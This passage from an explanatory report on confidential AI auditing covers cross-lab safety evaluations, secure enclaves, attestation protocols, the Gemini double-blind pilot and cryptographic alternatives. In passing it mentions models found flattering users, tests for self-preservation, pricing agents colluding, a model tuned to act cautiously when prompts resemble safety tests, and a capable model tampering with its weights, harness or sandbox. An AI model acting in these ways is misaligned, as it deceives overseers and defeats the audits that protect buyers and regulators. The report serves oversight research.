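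Anthropic tested for flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse, among other things. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. It was more worried about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* adds that Anthropic found some flattery in every model except o3.

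In what they called a joint evaluation, the companies tested the models separately. No Claude model negotiated with an OpenAI model, so the exercise could not have found the kind of effect Lee measured. The lack of a neutral auditor also affected the comparison. For one test, OpenAI's testers had developed conversations that made particular OpenAI models fail, then replayed them to Claude. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably helped Claude's score. An auditor of the purchasing market could make a similar mistake by refining its prompts on B's agent and then using them on C's.

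The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies nearly repeated the exercise in 2026. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a legally binding agreement that would have covered only released models. Each company would have used the other's interface and promised not to keep the other's data.

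According to coverage cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), the companies abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests that liability makes such deals unstable, because a company that releases a model after a rival's written warning has created evidence against itself. That motive is plausible, but no public evidence confirms it. The companies do not appear to have completed a repeat since.

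### What government institutes learned about method

Government AI institutes have more experience with joint testing. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes their third and largest attempt, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. Here too, the testers worked together but ran each agent alone. They were more interested in how to test agents than in how well these agents performed.

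One group, led by Singapore, tested whether two agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that all the agents' tools were simulated to avoid real-world accidents. The group wrote the tools by hand rather than using a language model to imitate them, as some existing tests do, because a model can respond differently each time. For the same reason, the auditor should program the purchasing market's rules directly.

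Two other language models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. They disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. Suppose that in the market test a model read each transcript to decide whether the sellers had coordinated, and it was wrong 23 percent of the time in both directions. True rates of 5 and 10 percent would then look like 25.7 and 28.4 percent, and telling them apart would take about 4,250 runs per line-up instead of 435. Using a fixed limit on the average price to identify coordination avoids this problem.

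A second group, led by Britain, gave two open models cybersecurity tasks and varied the settings. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test. In a joint audit, the developers would have to agree on those settings, since using a single temperature might put one developer's model at a disadvantage.

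Faults in the test machines also affected between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks that the agents failed. The broker could cause similar errors. If C's interface stops responding and the broker continues without a quote from C, B becomes the only seller and can charge any price. The auditor should discard such a run, or at least count it separately, rather than record B's high price as collusion.

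### When an interface is enough

The developers' interfaces are good enough for a first joint audit of public models, especially if the auditor plans to publish the test afterwards. They are also a sensible way to screen line-ups. The auditor could do the 900 screening runs through them, then change the costs, demand and scoring for the audit itself.

Evidence of coordination would be fairly convincing even without proof of which models were running. Neither B nor C has an obvious reason to substitute a worse-behaved model, unless it wants to make its rival look bad. A clean result is harder to trust, because either developer could have substituted a better-behaved model.

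An enclave is worth setting up when someone, such as a regulator deciding whether to let these agents set prices, will rely on a clean result. It also makes sense when the auditor wants to reuse a secret test on each new release, or when the prompts themselves are dangerous. Beers and Toner wrote in 2025 that future versions of one nonprofit's audit software could stop a developer from swapping the audited model or deleting its logs. An auditor that works only through interfaces has to rely on contracts to prevent either.

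## How an enclave runs a secret model on a secret test

An enclave lets an auditor run a secret test on a developer's secret model without either of them having to trust the machine's operator. Suppose the auditor has written 500 price histories, each ending where a seller must quote its next price, and wants to know how often developer B's model quotes above a secret limit. The enclave holds B's weights and the auditor's histories in encrypted memory, runs the test there, and releases only the score.

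### From a secret in the chip to the release of data

At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a unique secret number in each processor, which the processor uses to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine processor. AMD's processors also mix the version numbers of their firmware, the built-in software beneath the operating system, into the signing key, as Powell explains in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (2022). This prevents a machine with outdated firmware from producing the signature of an updated one.

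When someone starts an enclave, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that no software, including the cloud provider's, can read the key, so an operator who inspected the memory would find only encrypted data. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), some of which also have enclaves. NVIDIA's GPU enclaves need another enclave on the main processor to work, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

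Encryption does not show which software is running, so the chip also measures it. To measure software is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. AMD's chips build up the measurement as each page, or small block, of memory loads. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, next page, description of that page)

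The final value depends on every page and on their order. Once the first layer of software is running, it measures the next layer before handing over control, and this continues up to the application.

The chip then puts the measurements into a report and signs it, which completes the attestation. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated (or the key's hash), so that B can encrypt data that only this enclave can decrypt. It also includes a nonce, a random number that B has just chosen. Without the nonce, an impostor could present an old but genuine report, which is the reason AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* gives for using one.

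Before sending anything, B and the auditor each check the report, using a nonce of their own. They confirm that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is the one they chose and that the measurements match the values they expect. They also need to rule out debug mode, which lets an outsider monitor the enclave. This is easy to spot on Amazon's Nitro system, where an enclave in debug mode reports measurements that are all zeros, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*.

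B releases its weights only after a match. Because the files are so large, B would probably store an encrypted copy near the machine in advance and then send only the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and a developer, recommends this arrangement but warns about keeping the key in the cloud provider's own key service. That is the most convenient place, but an attacker who took over B's administrator account there could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights outside any enclave. B also has to stop accepting old enclave software with known flaws, or an attacker could start an old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw.

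### What a matching hash tells the parties

A match confirms that the enclave is running one particular program, but B can't learn from it what the program does. B's engineers can read the source code, but the chip measures the compiled program that the processor runs. Someone could publish harmless source code and load a program built from different code.

B can rule this out by compiling the source code and comparing hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code produces exactly the same file on anyone's computer. Any party can build the copy that runs, as long as the others can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues add that one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution, so B could leave the work to someone it trusts.

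Outsiders usually cannot reproduce the measurements of enclave software. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 deployments and could reproduce the measurements of only ten, seven from public documentation alone and three with help from the developers. For 77 percent of the deployments, outsiders could not try because the source code or an official measurement to compare against was missing. Only one of the 12 developers they interviewed called reproducibility a priority.

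Builds often failed to match for mundane reasons. Wilde and colleagues could match one version of CCF, a Microsoft framework, only after its developers revealed the name of the folder they had compiled it in. Enclave versions of the Nginx web server and the MongoDB database create a new security certificate during every build, and the certificate becomes part of the measurement, so no two builds match. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed for repeatable builds were reproducible, compared with about 5 percent of those with no identifiable build system. An auditor writing new software for an audit could use such tools from the start.

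Another option is an attestable build, which avoids the need to rebuild the program. An enclave compiles the source code and signs a statement linking the source's hash to the finished program's hash. *Kettle* (2026), which presents one such system, acknowledges that this saves work by shifting trust to the hardware. The compiling enclave also needs a trustworthy measurement, so Kettle's developers made the enclave's own build reproducible.

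The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the processor, its firmware, the operating system inside the enclave and the application. B can rebuild most of the software, but the firmware is closed, so B has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it. Trask and colleagues point out that the firmware is at least the same for every customer, so the operator of one machine can't use a special version against B.

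### Approved software can still leak

Encrypted memory keeps outsiders from reading the data, but the program inside has to decrypt the data to use it. If that program copies everything it receives to an outside server, the chip will still encrypt the program's memory and sign the report, just as it would for a program that kept the data private. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins. An administrator could log in and change the software after the parties had checked the report.

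Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore say that every party must be able to audit the enclave's source code. But in this case, B's inference code and the auditor's scoring code are both secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's solution is to make the enclave program a generic loader that contains no secrets. Everyone can read the loader, and the secret material arrives later in encrypted form.

This works well for weights and prompts, which are data. Secret code is harder to handle because the auditor's scoring program might ignore the quotes and return a piece of B's weights disguised as a score. The loader can run such code in a sandbox, a restricted area without network access, and accept only a whole number from 0 to 500 as the result. B then has to trust the sandbox and the limit on the result, which it can inspect, rather than the auditor's code.

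### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine these parts into a complete procedure. They assume a developer that won't share its weights, an auditor that shares its test only with a regulator, and a rented machine that neither side trusts. An attacker may intercept or alter network traffic, copy the machine's memory or restore it to an earlier state. They set six security goals:

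| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The signed report includes hashes of the model's weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test data stay secret |
| Transparency | Anyone can look up the hashes of the enclave software, model and test, and check how the software was built |
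| Statelessness | Nothing from one session remains in the next |
| Output verifiability | A user can confirm which model wrote a reply |

Each user session gets a new enclave with blank memory and no permanent storage, so it retains nothing from earlier sessions. In the purchasing market, each run would likewise get a new enclave. The agents could remember earlier rounds within a run, but a seller couldn't carry a pricing arrangement from one run into another.

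The protocol has three stages. In simplified form:

```
PREPARE (optional)
  Enclave:    create a key pair; publish a signed report
              with its measurements and public key
  Developer:  check the report; send the encrypted model M
  Enclave:    Mq = compress(M)
              publish a signed statement: hash(M) -> hash(Mq)
              return Mq, encrypted; shut down

AUDIT
  Enclave:    create a key pair; publish a signed report
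  Developer:  check the report; send Mq, encrypted
  Auditor:    check the report; send the test T, encrypted
  Enclave:    R = result of running T on Mq in a sandbox
              publish R and a signed statement:
                hash(Mq), hash(T) -> R
              shut down

ANSWER
  Enclave:    fetch the earlier statements; create a key pair;
              publish a signed report that includes them
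  Developer:  check the report; send the encrypted model
  Enclave:    if the model's hash doesn't match, shut down
  User:       check the report; send the encrypted prompt p
  Enclave:    x = the model's reply to p
              return x, encrypted, with a signed statement:
                hash(model), p, x, R
```

Enclaves can be short of memory, so in the preparation stage the enclave compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). The signed statement shows that the compressed model came from the original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then sell the full model and present the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. That seems too generous for prices, because the statement doesn't show that the two models behave alike. A model that quotes 105 after compression might quote 130 at full precision. A pricing audit should test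 the version that customers will use.

In the audit stage, B sees only the hash of the auditor's code. The sandbox stops that code from tampering with the rest of the enclave. The enclave produces a single combined result and publishes it, with the signed statement, in a transparency log that anyone can consult.

The paper's detailed listing omits the result R from the data that the enclave signs, although the main text includes it. This is presumably a slip, but in a system built from the listing, an attacker could attach a different score to a genuine signature. The pseudocode above includes R in the signed data. Schnabl and colleagues also left out protection against replayed reports, which they say a real system would need.

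### Proving that the model on sale is the audited one

The answer stage guards against a developer switching models after the audit. Suppose a wholesaler buys quotes from B's model. If B loads a different model, the hash won't match and the enclave shuts down. If the hash matches, each quote comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score. If the model starts quoting 130, the wholesaler can show a regulator that the audited model produced those quotes and that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that a customer could still try to reconstruct parts of the model by sending it many prompts.

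Imamura's similarly named *Attestable Audit* (2026) addresses the problem that outsiders can't rebuild a secret program or model to learn what its hash stands for, so they know only that "something with this digest is running". In Imamura's design for language models, an open-source server inside an enclave hashes the secret weights and includes the hash in the signed report. A certificate from an earlier audit links the same hash to a test score, so a customer can connect the running model to the score without seeing the weights.

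B could reuse one certificate wherever it deployed the same model. If someone later found a flaw in the enclave platform that produced the certificate, B would have to repeat the audit on a repaired platform. Imamura also wants a neutral company to host the audit, because researchers have extracted signing keys from enclave hardware with cheap equipment. So far Imamura has demonstrated only how certificates are produced, by running a security checker on Python code in an Intel enclave. The version for language models is still a design.

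B could also run many audits and publish only the flattering ones, as Imamura points out. The certificate would be genuine, but the customer wouldn't know about the failures. Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the certificate specify the test settings in advance. That stops B from searching for easy settings, though B could still repeat a noisy test until it got a good score. The auditor could make this harder by having the enclave record each audit in the public log before it starts.

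Matching weights don't guarantee the same behaviour either. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that an attestation should also cover the serving code and the settings for sampling, steering and filtering. After passing an audit, B could tell its agent in the system prompt to mark prices up by 30 percent, and the hash of the weights would stay the same. The signed statement for a pricing agent should therefore include hashes of the prompt, harness and tools. If the wholesaler writes its own prompt, only the weights can match, and the audit's result may not apply to the wholesaler's agent.

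Customers of the main commercial models can't yet make this check. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers enclave inference through its interface, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service. It calls the technology "near-term" because providers could adapt existing enclaves within two or three years if a regulator required it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), participants at a May workshop also thought it feasible to prove a model's version with current methods. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype.

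*From Models to Services* (2026) describes an alternative to enclaves called TOPLOC, in which the provider commits to fingerprints of the model's activations as it answers. A verifier can use these fingerprints to detect a changed model, prompt or numerical precision, but TOPLOC, like an enclave, needs the provider's cooperation.

### What the 2025 prototype achieved

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors and no GPU. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. It answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions; XSum, which tests summarization; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies. The model and benchmarks were all public, so this test of whether the method was practical put no one's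 secrets at risk.

For comparison, they ran the compressed model without an enclave and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU:

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
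| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues state that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but their prices give a ratio of about 48 ($5.80 ÷ $0.12). They may have used the wrong column, since the price of the four-core machine without an enclave gives roughly the ratio they state ($2.61 ÷ $0.12).

The enclave caused little of the slowness. It reduced speed by about 10 percent on the same four cores, whereas the GPU was 99 times as fast as those cores running without an enclave. The enclave doubled the hourly price because it required a larger machine to provide the same four cores. The scores changed little inside the enclave. The GPU version did better on MMLU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its higher precision and its ability to accept longer prompts.

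The full three-developer pricing audit would be impractical at the prototype's speed. It needs about 4.7 million replies. If each had 100 tokens, one enclave would take about eight years to generate them, and the ordinary GPU about 27 days. The 500 price histories alone would take the enclave about seven and a half hours, which is tolerable for a single test.

Nitro also requires an unusual amount of trust in one company. The attestation document comes from Amazon's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among customers, so Amazon both hosts the enclave and vouches for it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from different makers, so that readers can choose which maker's signature to trust. But the weights and the test would then be in several kinds of enclave, and a break in any one of them would expose both.

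GPU enclaves have since removed most of the speed problem. Schnabl and colleagues expected them to cut the overhead to as little as five times. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent on NVIDIA's H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found a loss of 1 to 3 percent on the newer B200 with well-configured software. The largest models are still difficult to fit, but a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B can now run in an enclave without compression, so the auditor can test the same weights that customers use.

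## Two pilots that kept both the model and the test secret

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has taken part in two trials of using GPU enclaves to keep both the model and the test secret. The 2024 trial used a public model and public data in place of secret ones, while the 2026 pilot used a proprietary Google model and unpublished test prompts. Both ran on PySyft, OpenMined's software for running approved code on data that the code's author never sees. OpenMined had already used PySyft to give four outside researchers access to the recommender systems of DailyMotion and LinkedIn, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website.

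### A rehearsal with public data

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 trial, in which Anthropic supplied the model and Britain's AISI hosted the test. The organisations used public material and handled it as if it were confidential. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the test was five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology problems.

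Each organisation ran its own PySyft server, which held the real material and a mock version of it. A mock has the same format as the original but contains invented data, so a researcher can write and debug an evaluation without access to the secret material. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Before the three machines could communicate, the organisations had to open their firewalls to one another.

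The researcher submitted the evaluation code with rules for its inputs, execution and output. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and signed their approval, and they could check the enclave's attestation themselves. The servers then sent the encrypted model and questions to the enclave. The enclave ran the code, returned the results to the researcher alone and shut down. A shared log let both sides check every action.

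With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4 percent of the total. People spent the other 27 minutes or so preparing and approving the computation.

The outside researcher could see the model's entire architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, but a developer would want to hide the architecture of a proprietary model. Participants also had to deal with a lot of technical detail during the process. They asked for something like a browser's lock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without listing the certificates behind it.

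### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite against unseen prompts

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Google had tried the same approach with real secrets. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum call the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "frontier class", which is generous for a small model from 2025. But it was proprietary, and Google had an interest in protecting it.

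Two outside organisations tested it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, says its full AILuminate benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories. AVERI's selection came from a reserve set that no model had processed. The selection covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other subjects. The suppliers who wrote the prompts had signed non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within its own working groups.

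MLCommons had good reason to be careful with its test data. Trask and colleagues, whose 2026 paper gives the fullest account of the pilot, cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on test data.

The enclave ran on a single Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Google streamed the uncompressed weights into it. Even the choice of machine reveals a little about the model, since its weights presumably fit into the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory.

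Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code, and the two agree to go ahead.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. In return it gets one privilege, the ability to turn the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions. Otherwise they can simply name a standard interface.
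5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, and can hide sensitive passages of the code from the other side.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. The table shows what this secrecy depended on.

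| Material | Could Google read it? | Could the evaluators read it? | What kept it secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's weights | Yes | No | Approved code that didn't copy the weights into the output |
| Gemini's inference code | Yes | Not all of it | Google withheld some proprietary parts |
| Test prompts | No | Yes | Encrypted memory, a truthful attestation and inference code that didn't pass them on |
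| Gemini's replies | No | Yes | The same, plus encryption of the replies on their way to the evaluator |

A diagram in the paper shows only aggregate scores leaving the enclave, but in AVERI's evaluation, AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's replies and judged them. Human judges avoid the errors that automated judges made in the government institutes' joint exercise. However, full replies carry far more information out of the enclave than a score does. Google also couldn't dispute AVERI's judgement of a particular reply, because it never saw the replies.

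### Approving code that is partly hidden

In step 6, each side may have to approve code that it can't fully read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would load secret code into a sandbox. Trask and colleagues propose restricting which functions the hidden code can call.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that much of a model's inference code consists of calls to functions in open-source libraries such as PyTorch, for example to add or multiply large tables of numbers. The functions are public, but the order and arrangement of the calls are the developer's secret. Most of the functions only do arithmetic and cannot, for example, open a network connection.

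A developer can therefore show most of its code and hide the rest. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed list, known as an allow-list. In the purchasing example, the auditor might see something like this when it reviews B's code:

```
def next_quote(price_history):
    x = to_numbers(price_history)
    x = [HIDDEN: 60 lines, which call only
         add, multiply, softmax, reshape]
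    return to_text(x)
```

The auditor doesn't learn how B's model works. But if the tool is reliable and the list contains only harmless functions, the auditor knows that the hidden lines can't send the price history to B.

An evaluator can hide its scoring code in the same way, but the list of functions then needs more care. Trask and colleagues specify that the listed functions must not leak the developer's secrets. Whether a function leaks them depends on its input, since even addition could turn B's weights into a "score" if it received them. The visible code would therefore have to show that the hidden lines receive only the model's replies, and it should limit the size of the result, as a sandbox would.

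An allow-list also doesn't prove that the developer supplied the right model. Hidden arithmetic could make a model more cautious whenever a prompt resembled a safety test, and the developer could also load different weights. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights in the enclave matched those behind Google's public service. As a simple check, an evaluator could send the 1,200 demonstration prompts that MLCommons has published to both copies of the model and compare the replies, without exposing any reserve prompts. This would catch a crude substitution but probably miss a subtle one.

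The software also has to isolate approved code when it runs. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier ran approved code without security checks or proper isolation, so a reviewer's mistake could have given an attacker control of the server. The 2026 pilot used a 0.10 version, which is outside the affected range.

### Where the pilot fell short of its own design

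Google didn't put all of its code through this process because Gemini relies on proprietary components, and rebuilding it from open-source ones was too much engineering for the project. Some of the code therefore went into the enclave without inspection or an allow-list. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew this and accepted it, but they don't mention whether Singapore's institute did.

The pilot's most serious weakness is probably that some of the software running alongside the decrypted prompts was closed code from Google, which wasn't supposed to see them. Google's model server received prompts through a channel between programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network connection, but it may still have been able to open one. There is no sign that the prompts leaked, but AVERI could not rule out a leak by reading the code.

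AVERI also couldn't fully check the enclave's operating system. Trask and colleagues' design calls for reproducible builds. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys as an input, so nobody else can produce an identical copy. Wilde and colleagues' survey of enclave deployments showed that the pilot was not unusual in this.

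Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. An enclave's user normally assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't conspire against them. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer, and AVERI relied on it to confirm that Google couldn't read the prompts. Verification was more independent in the 2024 rehearsal, because Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the enclave and neither had supplied the model or the test.

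Trask and colleagues acknowledge these shortcomings and say they will return to them in future work, but their paper gives no score for Gemini, number of prompts or running time. It refers to version 1.0 of the benchmark in one place and version 1.4 in another. Its figure of less than 5 percent overhead comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not the pilot, although other researchers have measured similar overhead on the H100.

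Without a score, readers can't tell whether Gemini did worse on the secret prompts than on published ones. A worse result would have been some evidence that the secrecy made a difference. The authors all come from organisations that took part. OpenMined refers readers to separate posts by AVERI and MLCommons.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with testing very capable models. They suggest that if a model tampered with its weights, harness or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This seems too optimistic, because a model might change the code after the chip had measured it, as they warn an administrator could do through a remote login. To catch that, the enclave would need another program that kept checking for changes while the model ran.

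### Real secrets from two parties

Despite these gaps, the 2026 pilot showed that organisations would trust the enclave with real secrets. The 2024 rehearsal could not show this because a leak would have harmed nobody. In 2026, MLCommons and Singapore's institute entrusted the enclave with unpublished prompts, and Google entrusted it with proprietary weights. Persuading lawyers and security staff to allow this may have been harder than building the system.

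Google took the smaller risk, however, because it loaded one of its less valuable models onto its own cloud, and the weights never left its infrastructure. In a joint audit, at least some of the developers would have to put their weights on someone else's machine. The pilot provides little evidence about whether they would agree to that.

An ordinary interface already protects the weights, so the enclave's main added benefit was hiding the test. An enclave could also give evaluators deeper access, such as to a model's activations, but in AVERI's evaluation the staff judged only the replies.

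The pilot didn't test interaction between agents either. AILuminate consists of separate prompts, so Gemini didn't have to use information from earlier rounds or respond to another company's model, the way a seller in the purchasing market would have to. The pilot therefore provides evidence about secrecy only between one developer and one evaluator, in a test of single replies.

Other governments may soon add to this work. NIST, the US standards agency, has announced that CAISI, its centre for AI standards and testing, will work with OpenMined on confidential evaluations using PySyft.

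### Whether people are now the bottleneck

Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review now hold back double-blind evaluation more than computing overhead does. The timing of the 2024 rehearsal fits this claim, but running five rows through GPT-2 was bound to be quick. Code review takes about as long for five rows as for five million, while computing time grows with every row. The full pricing audit would take weeks on an ordinary GPU, even with a small model.

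But 27 minutes surely understates the human work. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues planned to assess the bureaucratic burden by how long each organisation took to get permission for the trial, but they report only times from the call itself. The reviewers were also looking at a public model, with no proprietary code to argue over. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, worked with OpenMined for several months on outside safety tests of a non-public language model, though it is unclear how much of that time went on approvals. The 2026 paper gives no figures for staff time, legal work or code review.

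The 2026 pilot also faced an engineering obstacle, separate from computing overhead and coordination. Google would have had to rewrite part of Gemini's inference software before an evaluator could check all of it, and a larger model spread across many GPUs would need further engineering. The bottleneck claim is believable for a model that fits on one GPU and already runs on open-source code, but for the strongest proprietary models, the engineering could easily take longer than the paperwork.

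Some of the human work should shrink in repeat audits. If B releases a new model that runs on the same inference code, the auditor can keep its earlier approval of that code and B only has to supply new weights. This saving would matter more in a joint audit, where several developers might want to review each piece of code.

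## Using cryptography in place of trusted hardware

In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators had to trust Google's cloud and the makers of its chips. Three cryptographic methods could remove much of the need for that trust. Secure multi-party computation lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Homomorphic encryption lets a developer run its model on a test the developer can't read. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a reply without revealing the model. So far, only the proofs are fast enough for the purchasing market, and they don't hide the test from the developer.

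### Multi-party computation

Multi-party computation usually starts by splitting each secret into random pieces called shares. Suppose B's model contains the weight 7 and the auditor's test contains the number 5. Two servers will do the arithmetic, and their operators have promised not to combine their shares. Totals wrap around at 100, so 107 counts as 7.

```
               Server 1   Server 2   Together
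B's 7             62         45      107 -> 7
Auditor's 5       81         24      105 -> 5
Sum               43         69      112 -> 12
```

B picks one share, 62, at random and calculates the other, 45, so neither share alone reveals anything about the 7. To add the secrets, each server adds up its own column without contacting the other.

Multiplication is harder, because (62 + 45) × (81 + 24) includes terms such as 62 × 24, which need one share from each server. The usual solution relies on random numbers prepared in advance, such as 9, 3 and their product 27, which the servers hold only as shares. The servers then exchange messages to find out how far each secret is from its random number: 7 − 9 = −2 and 5 − 3 = 2. Nobody can recover the secrets from these differences without knowing the 9 and the 3. The product follows:

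7 × 5 = 27 + (−2 × 3) + (2 × 9) + (−2 × 2) = 35

Each server can calculate its share of this sum alone, but every multiplication needs an exchange of messages and new random numbers.

A language model multiplies large tables of numbers, and the servers can handle a whole table in one exchange. The model also performs non-linear steps between these multiplications, such as exponentials, divisions and checking whether a number is negative. These steps take many exchanges because a server that holds only one share of a hidden number can't tell whether the number is large or small, and each layer of the model has to wait for the one before. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use cryptography to keep prompts or weights private. They explain that multiplying tables is most of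 the work in ordinary inference, but the non-linear steps become most of the work when cryptography is used.

Multi-party computation can hide B's weights from the auditor and the test from B. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines it as a method in which no party learns more about the others' inputs than the output reveals. The output can still leak information, as it can with homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs. Multi-party computation also doesn't prove that B supplied the right weights. Das and colleagues count 55 of 62 systems that assume participants follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages, and only four that allow for participants who break it. Direct competitors might reasonably want one of those four.

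Progress on model size has stalled. In the review by Das and colleagues, the largest model protected with conventional cryptography has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B (7 billion weights) in one system and about eight in another, BumbleBee. Das and colleagues project minutes to hours per token for a model with 70 billion weights.

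Small models do much better. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports that two servers with one GPU each processed 128 tokens with BERT-large in 3.0 seconds. BERT-large has about 330 million weights and analyses text rather than writing it. The servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes of data and needed 37 gigabytes of keys, prepared in advance for that one calculation.

### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, B can calculate on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the auditor can read. A toy version, far too weak for real use, shows how. The auditor picks a secret key, 997. To encrypt a digit, it adds a random multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of 997:

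```
Encrypt 3:   3 + 20 + 5 × 997 = 5,008
Encrypt 2:   2 + 10 + 8 × 997 = 7,988
B multiplies:  5,008 × 7,988  = 40,003,904
```

The auditor divides the result by 997 and gets a remainder of 276, whose last digit is the answer, 6. B never learns any of the digits. Adding the encrypted numbers works too, giving a remainder of 35 and an answer of 5.

But the noise grows quickly. The two encrypted numbers started with remainders of 23 and 12, and their product has 276. If B multiplies by the encrypted 2 again, the remainder should be 3,312, but no remainder can exceed 996. So the auditor gets 321 and reads a last digit of 1, when the correct result, 12, ends in 2. Real schemes also allow only a limited number of multiplications before a step called bootstrapping has to refresh the encrypted number. *FESC* (2026) notes that bootstrapping takes substantial time and adds error.

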